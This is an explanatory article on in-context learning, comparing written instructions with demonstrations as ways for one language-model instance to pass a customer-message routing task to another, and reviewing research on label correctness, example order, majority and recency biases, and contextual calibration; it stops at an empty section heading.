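# Examples or Written Instructions: How One Language Model Instance Can Pass a Skill to Another

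## What does it mean to show a model a task, or to tell it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers build one by training a neural network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts each next piece of text well. GPT-3, the OpenAI model used in much of the early research on this subject, has 175 billion weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but a user can still change the prompt, which is the text the model receives and continues. A user who wants the model to do a particular task therefore has to convey it in text. The user can give an instruction, which describes the task in ordinary language, or a demonstration, which shows the task done by giving an input with its output and sometimes the reasoning in between.

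The choice between showing and telling also arises when models write prompts for one another. An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run thousands of instances at once, all with the same weights but each with only its own prompt. Suppose one instance has worked through two hundred customer messages, with staff corrections added to its prompt along the way, and now sorts them as the company wants. A fresh instance has none of this experience, because the weights have not changed. The experienced instance, the sender, has to write a message, and the fresh one, the receiver, has to do the task from it. The sender can write an instruction, copy out demonstrations, or do both, and what gets lost depends on which it chooses.

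### What goes into a prompt

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, write a prompt as

P(x) = [I, e1, ..., ek, x]

Here x is the new input, I is the instruction, and e1 to ek are k demonstrations. The square brackets mean only that the pieces are joined in order into one text. Any piece except x can be missing. A prompt with no demonstrations (k = 0) is zero-shot, one with a single demonstration is one-shot, and one with a handful is few-shot. In one prompt that Wan and colleagues print, the instruction is three rules about negative numbers in arithmetic, and the demonstration after it is a long expression worked out line by line.

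The shot terms came into common use with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. Until then, the usual way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on thousands of labelled examples (inputs with the right answer attached). Brown and colleagues kept the weights fixed and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with many. The last score equalled or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy also rose faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy did. The results were uneven, and on some tests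 of whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance. Even so, few-shot prompting became the standard way to give a language model a task.

When text in a prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights, researchers call the effect in-context learning. Many use the term only for demonstrations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue for a much wider sense that covers any case where earlier text helps a model predict later text, including instructions, explanations and requests to play a role. The wider sense suits a comparison of telling with showing, since both act through text in the prompt. The word "learning" can mislead, though, because the task may not be new to the model. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, practitioners often use the term for cases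 in which a model seems to pick up a new task, while Brown and colleagues meant it to cover tasks that the model had already met in training.

How a model responds to either kind of prompt depends on its training. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests with good responses, usually guided by human ratings. Lampinen and colleagues point out that even a base model adapts to some degree to a line like "Translate English to French", but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that training on human feedback particularly improves zero-shot ability. A reasoning model goes through a further stage, usually reinforcement learning, that rewards it for working out a long chain of thought (reasoning steps in text) before it answers. That stage may matter a good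 deal for instructions. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, found that most of the language models they tested made full use of a very specific description only with reasoning switched on. Much of the classic evidence comes from base models and may not apply to the models people use now.

### One rule, sent twice

Take a company that sorts customer messages between two teams. The sender has the rule and writes it down in two sentences:

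> Send a message to Billing if the customer wants money back or disputes a charge. Send every other message to Support.

The instruction makes most messages easy to sort, but a few remain unclear. "I don't recognise the payment of 9 May. What was it for?" might be a dispute or a question. "The app was down for three days. Can I have next month free?" asks for compensation, though not for money back. The company may have a settled practice for both, but the instruction doesn't include it, so the receiver has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words and on habits from training.

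Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often those habits meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs (explaining code, advising travellers, writing product descriptions) and built prompts that stated some and omitted others. When a prompt omitted a requirement, the rate at which models met it fell by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, models met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and lowest for conditional requirements, at 22.9%, which apply only in certain situations, like a warning about the weather. Handling the doubtful customer messages is also a conditional requirement.

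The three models in that comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and the one reasoning model among them, o3-mini, guessed somewhat more than the smallest of the others. Newer models may well guess more. But whether a free month counts as a refund is this company's decision, and even a very capable receiver can only guess at it. The sender could add a sentence for each doubtful case, but accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as Yang, Shi and their co-workers put more of them into one prompt.

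Now the sender drops the instruction and sends four demonstrations:

- "You charged me twice in March. Please refund one of the payments." → Billing
- "I cancelled last week and still paid for this month. I want that money back." → Billing
- "The app closes whenever I open the settings page." → Support
- "How do I change the language of the menus?" → Support

At least four rules fit these four lines, including the one a human reader would immediately assume is intended. Two new messages are enough to tell all of them apart.

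| Rule that fits all four demonstrations | "Where can I find last month's invoice?" | "The app has crashed daily since Tuesday. Please help." |
|---|---|---|
| The customer wants money back or disputes a charge | Support | Support |
| The message concerns money in any way | Billing | Support |
| The message mentions a date or a period | Billing | Billing |
| The message has two sentences | Support | Billing |

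If the sender adds these two messages, both labeled Support, the intended rule is the only one in the table that still fits the examples. The earlier doubtful cases remain doubtful unless the sender includes them too.

Demonstrations, then, work by exclusion. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple case. "Albert Einstein was..." could continue with "physicist", "German" or "wise", but after examples of Tesla the inventor, Newton the mathematician and Curie the chemist, only the occupation fits the pattern. When the demonstrations leave more than one rule possible, the model's own biases determine which one it follows. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models sixteen demonstrations, labelled only 1 or 0, in which every positive text was a film review and every negative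 one a restaurant review. The labels could therefore stand for sentiment or topic. When tested on cases where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, the models strongly favoured sentiment. Given the same demonstrations on questions about pairs of sentences, the base model tended to follow surface cues such as shared words, while an instruction-tuned version tended to follow the meaning. So a set of demonstrations that works for one model may mislead another.

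Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, put a number on how much a demonstration excludes. In their set-up the hidden rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication of two numbers, with the remainder after division by 17 as the answer. Answers are right 95% of the time. An ideal reasoner starts with even odds between addition and, say, subtraction, and multiplies those odds after each demonstration by

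p(answer | addition) / p(answer | subtraction)

The demonstration (0, 0) → 0 fits all three rules equally well, so its ratio is 1 and repeating it does not change the odds. For inputs on which the three rules give three different answers, the logarithm of the ratio averages 5.41, so a typical demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of addition by a little over 200. If only one demonstration in four is of this kind, the average falls to 1.35, a factor of about 4 per demonstration. Small networks that Tong and colleagues trained on the puzzle were much slower than the ideal reasoner, but their learning also depended on how many such examples they received.

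The same team compared ambiguous with identifying demonstrations on ordinary-language tasks. On a task about sports, Qwen-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an accuracy of 0.27 with two ambiguous examples and 0.20 with eight. With identifying examples, its accuracy rose from 0.42 with two to 0.60 with eight, so on this task extra examples helped only when they narrowed the choice. But on a second task, about people, the same model did worse with eight identifying examples (0.85) than with two (0.94).

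### Recognising a task and learning one

In the routing example, the receiver already has nearly everything it needs. Its training text covered refunds, complaints and support desks, so the message only has to indicate which known distinction the company wants. If the labels were "Desk 4" and "Desk 7" and the company assigned customers to desks by a private scheme, the message would have to supply the rule itself. "Passing on a skill" can mean indicating a distinction the receiver already knows or teaching it a new rule.

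Brown and colleagues noticed this ambiguity in their results but did not resolve it. They placed tasks along a spectrum, with translation near one end because GPT-3 must have learned it in training. Unscrambling words and using invented words were near the other end, because GPT-3 probably learned these from the prompt.

A year later, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the word "learners" in the GPT-3 paper's title was often wrong. They reasoned that a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so examples in a translation prompt must mainly help the model locate a task it has already learned. A good zero-shot prompt should then do about as well as one with examples. They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Their prompt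 contained only the French phrase and the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon.

On Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, this bare prompt scored 33.3, against 27.9 for a ten-example prompt in the style of the GPT-3 paper. Adding ten examples in the colon format barely changed the score (33.4), and adding one lowered it to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. On the smaller Babbage, the colon prompt scored lower than the ten-example prompt, 23.5 to 25.1, but a different zero-shot prompt, which presented the translation as the work of a masterful translator, scored 26.5. The GPT-3 paper's own scores with 64 examples were higher than all of these (36.4 and 38.3 on models that Reynolds and McDonell took to be the same sizes), but they could not rerun that condition.

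The experiment supports Reynolds and McDonell's reading for translation. But it covers only one language pair and a task chosen because GPT-3 could already do it, so it cannot show that examples never teach. Their argument also applies to instructions, since "Translate French to English" contains no French for the model to learn from. They call such a phrase a signifier, a pattern that triggers a behaviour without explaining how to carry it out.

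Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities their names. Task recognition means that the model identifies a task from the demonstrations and applies what it already has from training. Task learning means that it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not have. Their formal test for pure recognition is that the pairing carries no weight:

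p(y | x, {(xi, yi)}) = p(y | x, {xi}, {yi})

On the left, the model receives each input xi paired with its label yi. On the right, it receives the same inputs and labels without the pairing. If its prediction y for the new input x is the same in both cases, it has used the demonstrations only to recognize what kind of task this is. Pan and colleagues scrambled or replaced the labels and found that recognition stayed about level with larger models and more demonstrations, while learning improved with both.

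Pan and colleagues concede that the boundary between recognizing a task and learning one may be blurry, because a model that seems to learn a new mapping could be matching it to a concept from training. Learning would then be an advanced form of recognition. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) includes two test tasks that illustrate the difficulty. Models do well on both with examples and only at chance without them. In one, the model must work out which arithmetic operation produced the answers. It already learned addition in training, so the examples reveal only that addition is the operation in use. The other task pairs invented words with real concepts, and it is the clearer case of learning because the model can get those pairings only from the prompt.

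Some evidence suggests that the distinction corresponds to something inside the models. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In open models with 3 to 34 billion weights, they found that some heads push the model towards the set of possible labels, while others, with little overlap, push it towards the correct label within that set. They use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues do, to cover only which labels are candidates. The models they studied are also small by current standards.

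### Splitting work among instances

Senders and receivers interact most often in a decomposition scheme, which splits a problem into parts and gives each part to a separate instance, called a worker, that sees only its part. One advantage is that the parts can be familiar when the whole is not. Tong and colleagues give the example of adding two seven-digit numbers, which a plan can break into small operations that the model already performs reliably. In their analysis, the errors of the steps add up, so one step that the model does badly can ruin a good plan. A person or program has to write each worker's prompt, and toolkits such as DSPy exist partly to do this by building demonstrations into prompts automatically.

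The harder cases involve tacit knowledge, skill that its holder can use but cannot fully state. Most people can tell a forced smile from a real one but would struggle to explain how. An experienced clerk may know that "So what are you going to do about it?" usually comes from someone who wants a refund, without ever having thought of this as a rule. Similarly, a model instance with two hundred corrected messages in its prompt could send that message to the right team but leave the case out of any rule it writes. A worker that receives only the rule would then send the message to Support.

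## Do the answers in the examples have to be correct?

A sender that copies demonstrations may also copy their mistakes. Suppose it passes on sixteen customer messages, and about half of them name the wrong team. An ordinary classifier trained on those labels would be useless, because labels that are right half the time carry no information about which message goes where. The language models of 2022 behaved differently, at least on the first tasks researchers tried.

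Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights. The largest was the base version of GPT-3. One of the smallest, MetaICL, had extra training on prompts made of demonstrations. They ran each model in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, p(y | x). The channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable, p(x | y).

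The tests covered 26 datasets. Sixteen were classification tasks, such as spotting hate speech or deciding whether one sentence implies another, and ten were multiple-choice tasks. GPT-3 and the next largest model were tested on only six of these. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, either with their correct labels or with labels drawn at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

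Some losses were larger than those averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news phrases. Three of the smaller models also did no better than guessing on many classification datasets under the direct method, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much.

### What a demonstration conveys besides its answer

The example "The app closes whenever I open the settings page. → Support" pairs one message with one team, which Min and colleagues call the input-label mapping. It also shows what kind of text to expect (the input distribution), what an answer can be (the label space), and that an answer follows each text (the format). Random labels destroy only the mapping, so Min and colleagues also damaged the other parts to see what they contribute.

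| Change to the demonstrations | What the prompt still conveys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | Inputs, label space, format | 0 to 5 points below correct labels |
| A wrong label every time | Inputs, label space, format | Three set-ups keep 92%, 97% and 100% of the gain over zero-shot; a fourth loses nearly 10 points |
| Random news sentences as inputs, with random labels | Label space, format | A further 3 to 16 points lost, with one exception |
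| Random English words as labels | Inputs, format | A further 5 to 16 points lost with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Half of each pair | Close to no demonstrations at all, or worse |

MetaICL with the direct method is the exception in the third row. Its prompts paired random news sentences with random labels, so they matched the task only in the list of possible answers and the layout. Even so, they kept 95% of the gain from proper demonstrations in classification and 82% in multiple choice. The extra training on demonstrations seems to have made the model depend on the layout and not on the pairings.

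Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels. The models did learn in a looser sense, because the demonstrations adapted them to the texts, the answers and the layout. Min and colleagues suspected that instructions also work by bringing out an ability the model already has, but they did not test this. Reynolds and McDonell had argued that a good zero-shot prompt can replace examples, whereas Min and colleagues thought examples were the easiest and least ambiguous way to indicate a task.

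### How much signal random labels contain

Random labels are often correct by chance, which limits the damage they do. With two equally likely labels, 8 of 16 demonstrations are correct on average, and about 92% of such prompts contain between 5 and 11 correct ones. With three labels, the average is 5.3. If the dataset is unbalanced, drawing labels in its own proportions raises the average. For example, if 80% of the texts carry one label and 20% the other, each drawn label is correct with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so about 11 of 16 are correct on average. When Min and colleagues drew labels in proportion to the dataset, the loss for GPT-J with the channel method shrank from 5.0 points to 3.5.

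So a receiver that already leans towards the ordinary rule will find plenty of demonstrations that fit it, but the wrong labels can cancel out the correct ones. An ideal reasoner might compare the ordinary rule with its exact reverse, assuming that one label in twenty is a mistake. Each correct label then multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary rule by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and each wrong label divides them by 19. With eight of each, the odds don't change, and the reasoner's prior belief decides the answer. Random labels do little to teach the ordinary rule, but they don't count against it either.

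The results from prompts in which every label is wrong rule this out as a full explanation. With two labels, the sixteen pairs in such a prompt all demonstrate the reverse rule, and they divide the odds by 19¹⁶, or about 3 × 10²⁰. A model that read the pairs as the ideal reasoner does would answer almost every question wrongly. But MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification, and three of the five classification datasets in that test had only two labels. GPT-J, which lost nearly 10 points there, still did better than with no demonstrations. On these tasks the models mostly used the prompt to recognise the task, and the answers came from training.

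Multiple-choice tasks are weaker evidence on this point. Each question can have several wrong options, so a series of wrong answers doesn't give a model a rule to follow.

### Averages and easy tasks

Other researchers soon found settings in which the labels mattered a great deal. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, reported a gap of as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels for GPT-J on a hate speech dataset. They proposed two measures to replace impressions from averages. The first, sensitivity, is the slope β₁ of a straight line through the scores,

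y = β₀ + β₁s

where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of demonstrations with a correct label. The other compares the loss from random labels with the whole gain from demonstrations:

GLER = (y_correct − y_random) / (y_correct − y_zero-shot)

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is the share of the gain from demonstrations that depends on their labels being correct. If a model scores 50% with no demonstrations, 80% with correctly labeled ones and 70% with randomly labeled ones, its GLER is 10/30, or one third.

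Across 17 classification datasets, average sensitivity was 0.309 in their own set-up. At that slope, each wrong label in a prompt of sixteen lowers the score by about 1.9 points, and making half of them wrong lowers it by about 15, far more than the 2.6 that Min and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from defensible choices by both teams. For instance, the channel method is less sensitive to labels than the direct method, and the two teams scored the answers differently. Some of the effect on the hate speech data came from unbalanced label counts, which changed when the labels were corrupted, but sensitivity on datasets of that kind stayed well above zero when the demonstrations were balanced.

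Sensitivity also varied widely between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815. The models struggled to classify at all on most of the datasets with the lowest values. When correct demonstrations don't help a model, replacing them with incorrect ones takes away no benefit, so averaging these tasks with the rest makes labels look unimportant.

In one of their tests, describing the task in more detail reduced the harm from wrong labels without lowering accuracy when the labels were correct. The two models tested had only 6 and 20 billion weights, but the result suggests that a sender unsure whether its examples are correct should send an instruction with them.

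Accuracy can also hide the harm done by random labels, because an answer still counts as correct if the probability a model assigns to the right label drops from 0.95 to 0.60. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore tracked the probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, for every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. They used open models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on nine classification tasks. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always lowered the probability of the right answer. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion weights, this happened on all nine tasks. The harm grew with the number of demonstrations, which Min and colleagues had fixed at 16 in their main experiments.

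Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of them gave models private messages they had sent each other and asked which of the two had written each one. All the models but one beat chance, and larger ones did better. The models could learn this task only from the pairing of message and author in the examples, as they would have to if the company sent customer messages to "Desk 4" and "Desk 7" by a private scheme. The general claim that models do not learn input-label links from a prompt is therefore false, even for models from 2023.

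### Larger models follow the pairs more closely

Model size accounts for much of the disagreement. Most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion weights. To separate task recognition from task learning, Pan and colleagues tested models on 16 classification datasets with correct labels, with random labels, and with correct pairings whose labels were replaced by arbitrary symbols such as numbers. The symbols contain no information about the task, so a model can use them only by learning from the pairs.

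With eight demonstrations, small models did about as well on random labels as on correct ones. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored around 10 points above chance with random labels, just by recognising the task. Larger models did much better with the symbols, and with 16 demonstrations the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-weight model called OPT scored as well with the symbols as with the ordinary labels. The improvement was smaller for judging whether one sentence implies another than for judging sentiment, so harder tasks still depended more on what the models already knew.

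The two abilities may even interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both during language model training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition is associated with worse performance from demonstrations.

Reversed labels are a harsher test, because the demonstrations then contradict what the model knows. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that a positive film review was labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, a model that ignores the swap keeps its score, while one that follows it falls below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every original answer.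 Every size of the original GPT-3 fell no further than chance, as if the demonstrations had cancelled the model's prior knowledge without replacing it.

Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow reversed labels. When all the labels in the examples were reversed, the untuned models' accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell below chance. The tuned versions were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but they kept more closely to the usual meaning of words like "positive". Some instruction-tuned models do follow reversed labels, though. text-davinci-002 belongs to an instruction-tuned family and followed the reversal more closely than any of the PaLM models.

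Kossen and colleagues doubt that large models really override what they learned in training. In their experiments, models did learn reversed labels to some extent, including small models that should have ignored them according to Wei and colleagues. But the models remained less certain of their answers than with ordinary labels, and the gap levelled off instead of closing as the researchers added demonstrations. Telling the models about the reversal in an instruction helped at first and then stopped helping. The two findings are compatible, because large models can give mostly reversed answers while the original association still lowers their confidence. Kossen and colleagues left out models trained on human feedback, and the largest model they tested was much smaller than the biggest PaLM.

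### Wrong reasoning with the right answer

Demonstrations can also contain a chain of thought, and a sender can get the reasoning wrong even when the final answer is right. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote such demonstrations by hand in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, they ate 35, and the question is how many are left. A sensible solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The altered version works out that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, for no reason given in the problem, to get 39.

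On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, text-davinci-002 solved 15.4% with demonstrations that gave only answers, 48.5% with valid reasoning and 39.5% with invalid reasoning. The invalid demonstrations thus kept 81% of the score achieved with valid ones, and 73% of the gain over answers alone. When the model got a problem right, its steps were nearly always sound, so it was not imitating the bad logic. It seems to have learned from the examples mainly to work through the problem in steps.

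Other flaws in the examples lowered the score much more. Scrambling the order of the steps cut it to 23.1%. When the steps involved numbers and things unrelated to the question, it fell to 11.0%, below the score with no reasoning shown. Unlike an irrelevant demonstration, one with faulty arithmetic still shows a step-by-step attempt at the question.

These results are largely outdated for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought without anyone showing them how. They also provide little evidence about tasks where the receiver lacks the method. Text-davinci-002 could already add and subtract, and the correct final answers in the demonstrations didn't push it toward a different method.

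### Correct examples that mislead

If models take more from a demonstration than its answer, then a demonstration with a correct answer can also do harm. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested this by editing the inputs and then updating the labels to match. "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive. With "can't" in place of "can" it becomes negative, and its new label is also correct. They define the usefulness of demonstration i as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it:

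usefulness(i) = error(D without i) − error(D)

Here D is the full set of demonstrations. A negative value means the demonstration does harm. The value depends on the other demonstrations and on the questions that follow, whereas the correctness of a label depends only on its input.

With 32 demonstrations on film-review sentiment, Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% when all of them were ordinary and 56.9% when all were edited. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Accuracy dropped even though every prompt explicitly told the model to do sentiment analysis. It fell only mildly when Qiu and colleagues swapped in neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", so the models hadn't simply lost track of the task. The researchers suggest that a prompt full of negated sentences leads a model to treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to sentences that contain no negation.

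The largest models in the recent Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 families were almost unaffected on this task. For the hard version of a logic test, Qiu and colleagues edited the eight demonstrations by adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it got with no demonstrations. Larger open models of 2026 seem to cope well with correct but unusual examples, though the study covers only three kinds of task and only models with public weights.

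Wrong answers seem to do much more harm when the receiver can learn the task only from the examples. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models on two tasks they could do only at chance without examples. When a single demonstration broke the rule, accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. The drop persisted with eight demonstrations, seven of them right, though an ideal reasoner would treat the odd one out as a slip. On the task of inferring an arithmetic operation, when the corrupted demonstration changed Qwen3-4B's answer from correct to wrong, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases. The four models in the study are small, with at most 8 billion weights.

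Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network's internal activity, detected traces of both the right and the wrong rule in these models' early and middle layers. A clear preference appeared only in the late layers, and sometimes it was for the wrong rule. Switching off five to ten of the attention heads that the study linked to this failure improved accuracy in most cases, by up to 11%, while switching off random heads made it worse. So at least part of the problem is how these small models weigh seven demonstrations against one.

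### Which mistakes a sender can afford

As a rough test, a sender can cover up the answers in its demonstrations and consider whether the receiver could fill them in. For messages about double charges and crashing apps, it mostly could. The 2022 result still makes sense there, because the receiver can recognize the familiar distinction between billing and technical support despite a few wrong labels. Even then, it is unclear how many wrong labels are safe. They hurt performance much more on some datasets than on others, and larger models, which learn more from the pairs, can be hurt more when many of the pairs are wrong.

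With "Desk 4" and "Desk 7", the receiver could not fill in the answers itself, so each wrong label damages the only evidence it has. The doubtful messages fall in between. Suppose the company sends requests for a free month to Billing, but the sender mislabels its one example of such a request as Support. The receiver could not recognize the error from its training. Mistakes are hardest to catch in the cases that most need a demonstration, so a sender that can check only some of its examples should check those.

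It is less clear how far this carries over to the strongest models of 2026, because neither of the 2026 studies reverses all the labels. They don't show whether today's large reasoning models would follow sixteen reversed examples, ignore them or notice the conflict. Most of the evidence also comes from classification, where an answer is one of a few labels. Min and colleagues guessed that correct outputs might matter little for free-form writing too, but didn't test this, partly because it is hard to make an output wrong for its input without also changing what outputs in general look like.

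## What else do examples change in a model's output?

Examples can mislead the receiver even when every answer is correct. A set of eight might show the rule, but also that "yes" is the usual answer, that the latest answer was "no", and that replies run to about forty words. These features help a language model predict how a text continues, so the receiver tends to reproduce them even if the sender didn't mean them as part of the task.

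### Frequent answers and recent answers

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied why GPT-3's accuracy varied between prompts that a person would call equivalent. Some of their prompts contained four film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Changing only the order of the reviews could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples.

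Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to three biases in GPT-3. It favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt (majority-label bias), answers near the prompt's end (recency bias), and words that are common in ordinary text (common-token bias). On a task with fourteen topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and they attributed such drops to the model repeating the only label it had seen. Recency could outweigh the majority. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative, though half of them were positive. The common-token bias comes from training, but it matters when a sender chooses names for its labels. On the fourteen-topic task, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", though the topics were equally common.

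Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights and found no rule for a good order. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% on the next size down. A sender therefore can't assume that an order that works for its own model will work for a different one, though a receiver with the same weights should respond to it the same way. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation of the scores was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest, but it was still 7.3 for the largest on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

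Most of the bad orders failed in the same way, with the model giving far too many inputs the same label. Lu and colleagues used this symptom to pick an order without any extra labelled data. The model first writes new inputs in the style of the demonstrations. It then labels them under each possible order, and the researchers compute

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the inputs that got label v. H is largest when all labels come out equally often, so they kept the orders with a high H. This method and a close variant raised accuracy by 13% on average, relative to the starting score, over eleven tasks. It assumes that the true answers are evenly spread. In an inbox where nine messages in ten belong to Support, it would favour an order that sends too many to Billing.

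### Six "yes" and two "no"

Suppose the company wants to know whether a message needs a same-day reply. The sender passes on eight correct examples, six answered "yes" and two answered "no".

If the sender drew them at random from the inbox, the proportion is useful evidence. An ideal reasoner with no earlier view of how common "yes" is would estimate its share from k "yes" answers in n examples as

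(k + 1) / (n + 2) = 7 / 10

Now a doubtful message arrives, with wording 1.5 times as common among "no" messages as among "yes" messages. If the two answers were equally common overall, the reasoner would say "no" with 60% confidence. With a 70% share for "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" are (0.7 / 0.3) × (1 / 1.5), about 1.56, so the reasoner says "yes" with 61% confidence. The change is an improvement if the inbox really has about that share of "yes" messages. It is a mistake if the sender picked six "yes" messages because urgent cases take more explaining, and the reasoner can't tell from the eight lines how the sender chose them.

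The ideal reasoner would also ignore the order of the examples, but Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that small open models do not. They gave the models long sequences of coin flips and fitted an updating rule to the models' probabilities. Applied to yes/no examples, the rule keeps one total for "yes" and one for "no", both starting at 1. With each new example, it multiplies both totals by a number γ, then adds 1 to the total for the answer just seen. The estimated share of "yes" is its total divided by the sum of the two.

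With γ = 1, every example counts equally. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so older flips counted less than recent ones, and in some models their weight dropped very quickly. The best-fitting value for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88 in its base version and 0.47 after instruction tuning. Applying those values to the eight examples gives the following estimates for the share of "yes".

| Order of the eight examples | γ = 1 | γ = 0.88 | γ = 0.47 |
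|---|---|---|---|
| Both "no" examples first | 70% | 80% | 99% |
| Both "no" examples last | 70% | 63% | 22% |

The researchers fitted these values to coin flips, where a model has only earlier outcomes to use. The text of a customer message would normally matter much more, so the table illustrates how strongly order can affect a model's output but does not predict how a receiver would sort real messages.

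### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring the leaning and dividing it out. They replaced the new input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 should have rated "N/A" as equally likely to be either, but it gave "positive" 61.8%. They corrected the real predictions with

q = softmax(Wp + b), where W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

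Here p is the list of probabilities that the model gives the labels for the real input, p_cf is the same list for the content-free input "N/A", and q is the corrected list. The matrix W divides each label's probability in p by its probability in p_cf. The softmax function makes the results sum to one without changing their ranking, so the corrected answer is the label with the largest p / p_cf.

Suppose the receiver with six "yes" and two "no" examples gives "yes" a 75% probability when the input is "N/A" and 60% when the input is a real message. The corrected scores for the message are 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 for "yes" and 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 for "no", so the answer changes to "no". The receiver now answers "yes" only when it gives "yes" a probability above 75%. Moving the threshold can recover much of the lost accuracy when the model still ranks the inputs well. For one of the film-review prompts,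 Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. Calibration improved average accuracy by as much as 30 percentage points.

The method treats every leaning as an error. If six in ten messages really do need a same-day reply, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities discards that information. Lu and colleagues also found that calibrated scores were much higher but still varied greatly with the order of the examples. Later versions estimate the leaning differently. Domain-context calibration, which the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts.

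All these corrections need the model's probabilities, which closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude don't provide, according to Gupta and colleagues. Reasoning models are also harder to correct because their answers depend on a chain of thought they haven't yet written when they read the input. A sender that can't calibrate the receiver can still give equal numbers of examples for each label, in mixed order, unless the examples are meant to convey the label proportions.

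### What answers copy from examples

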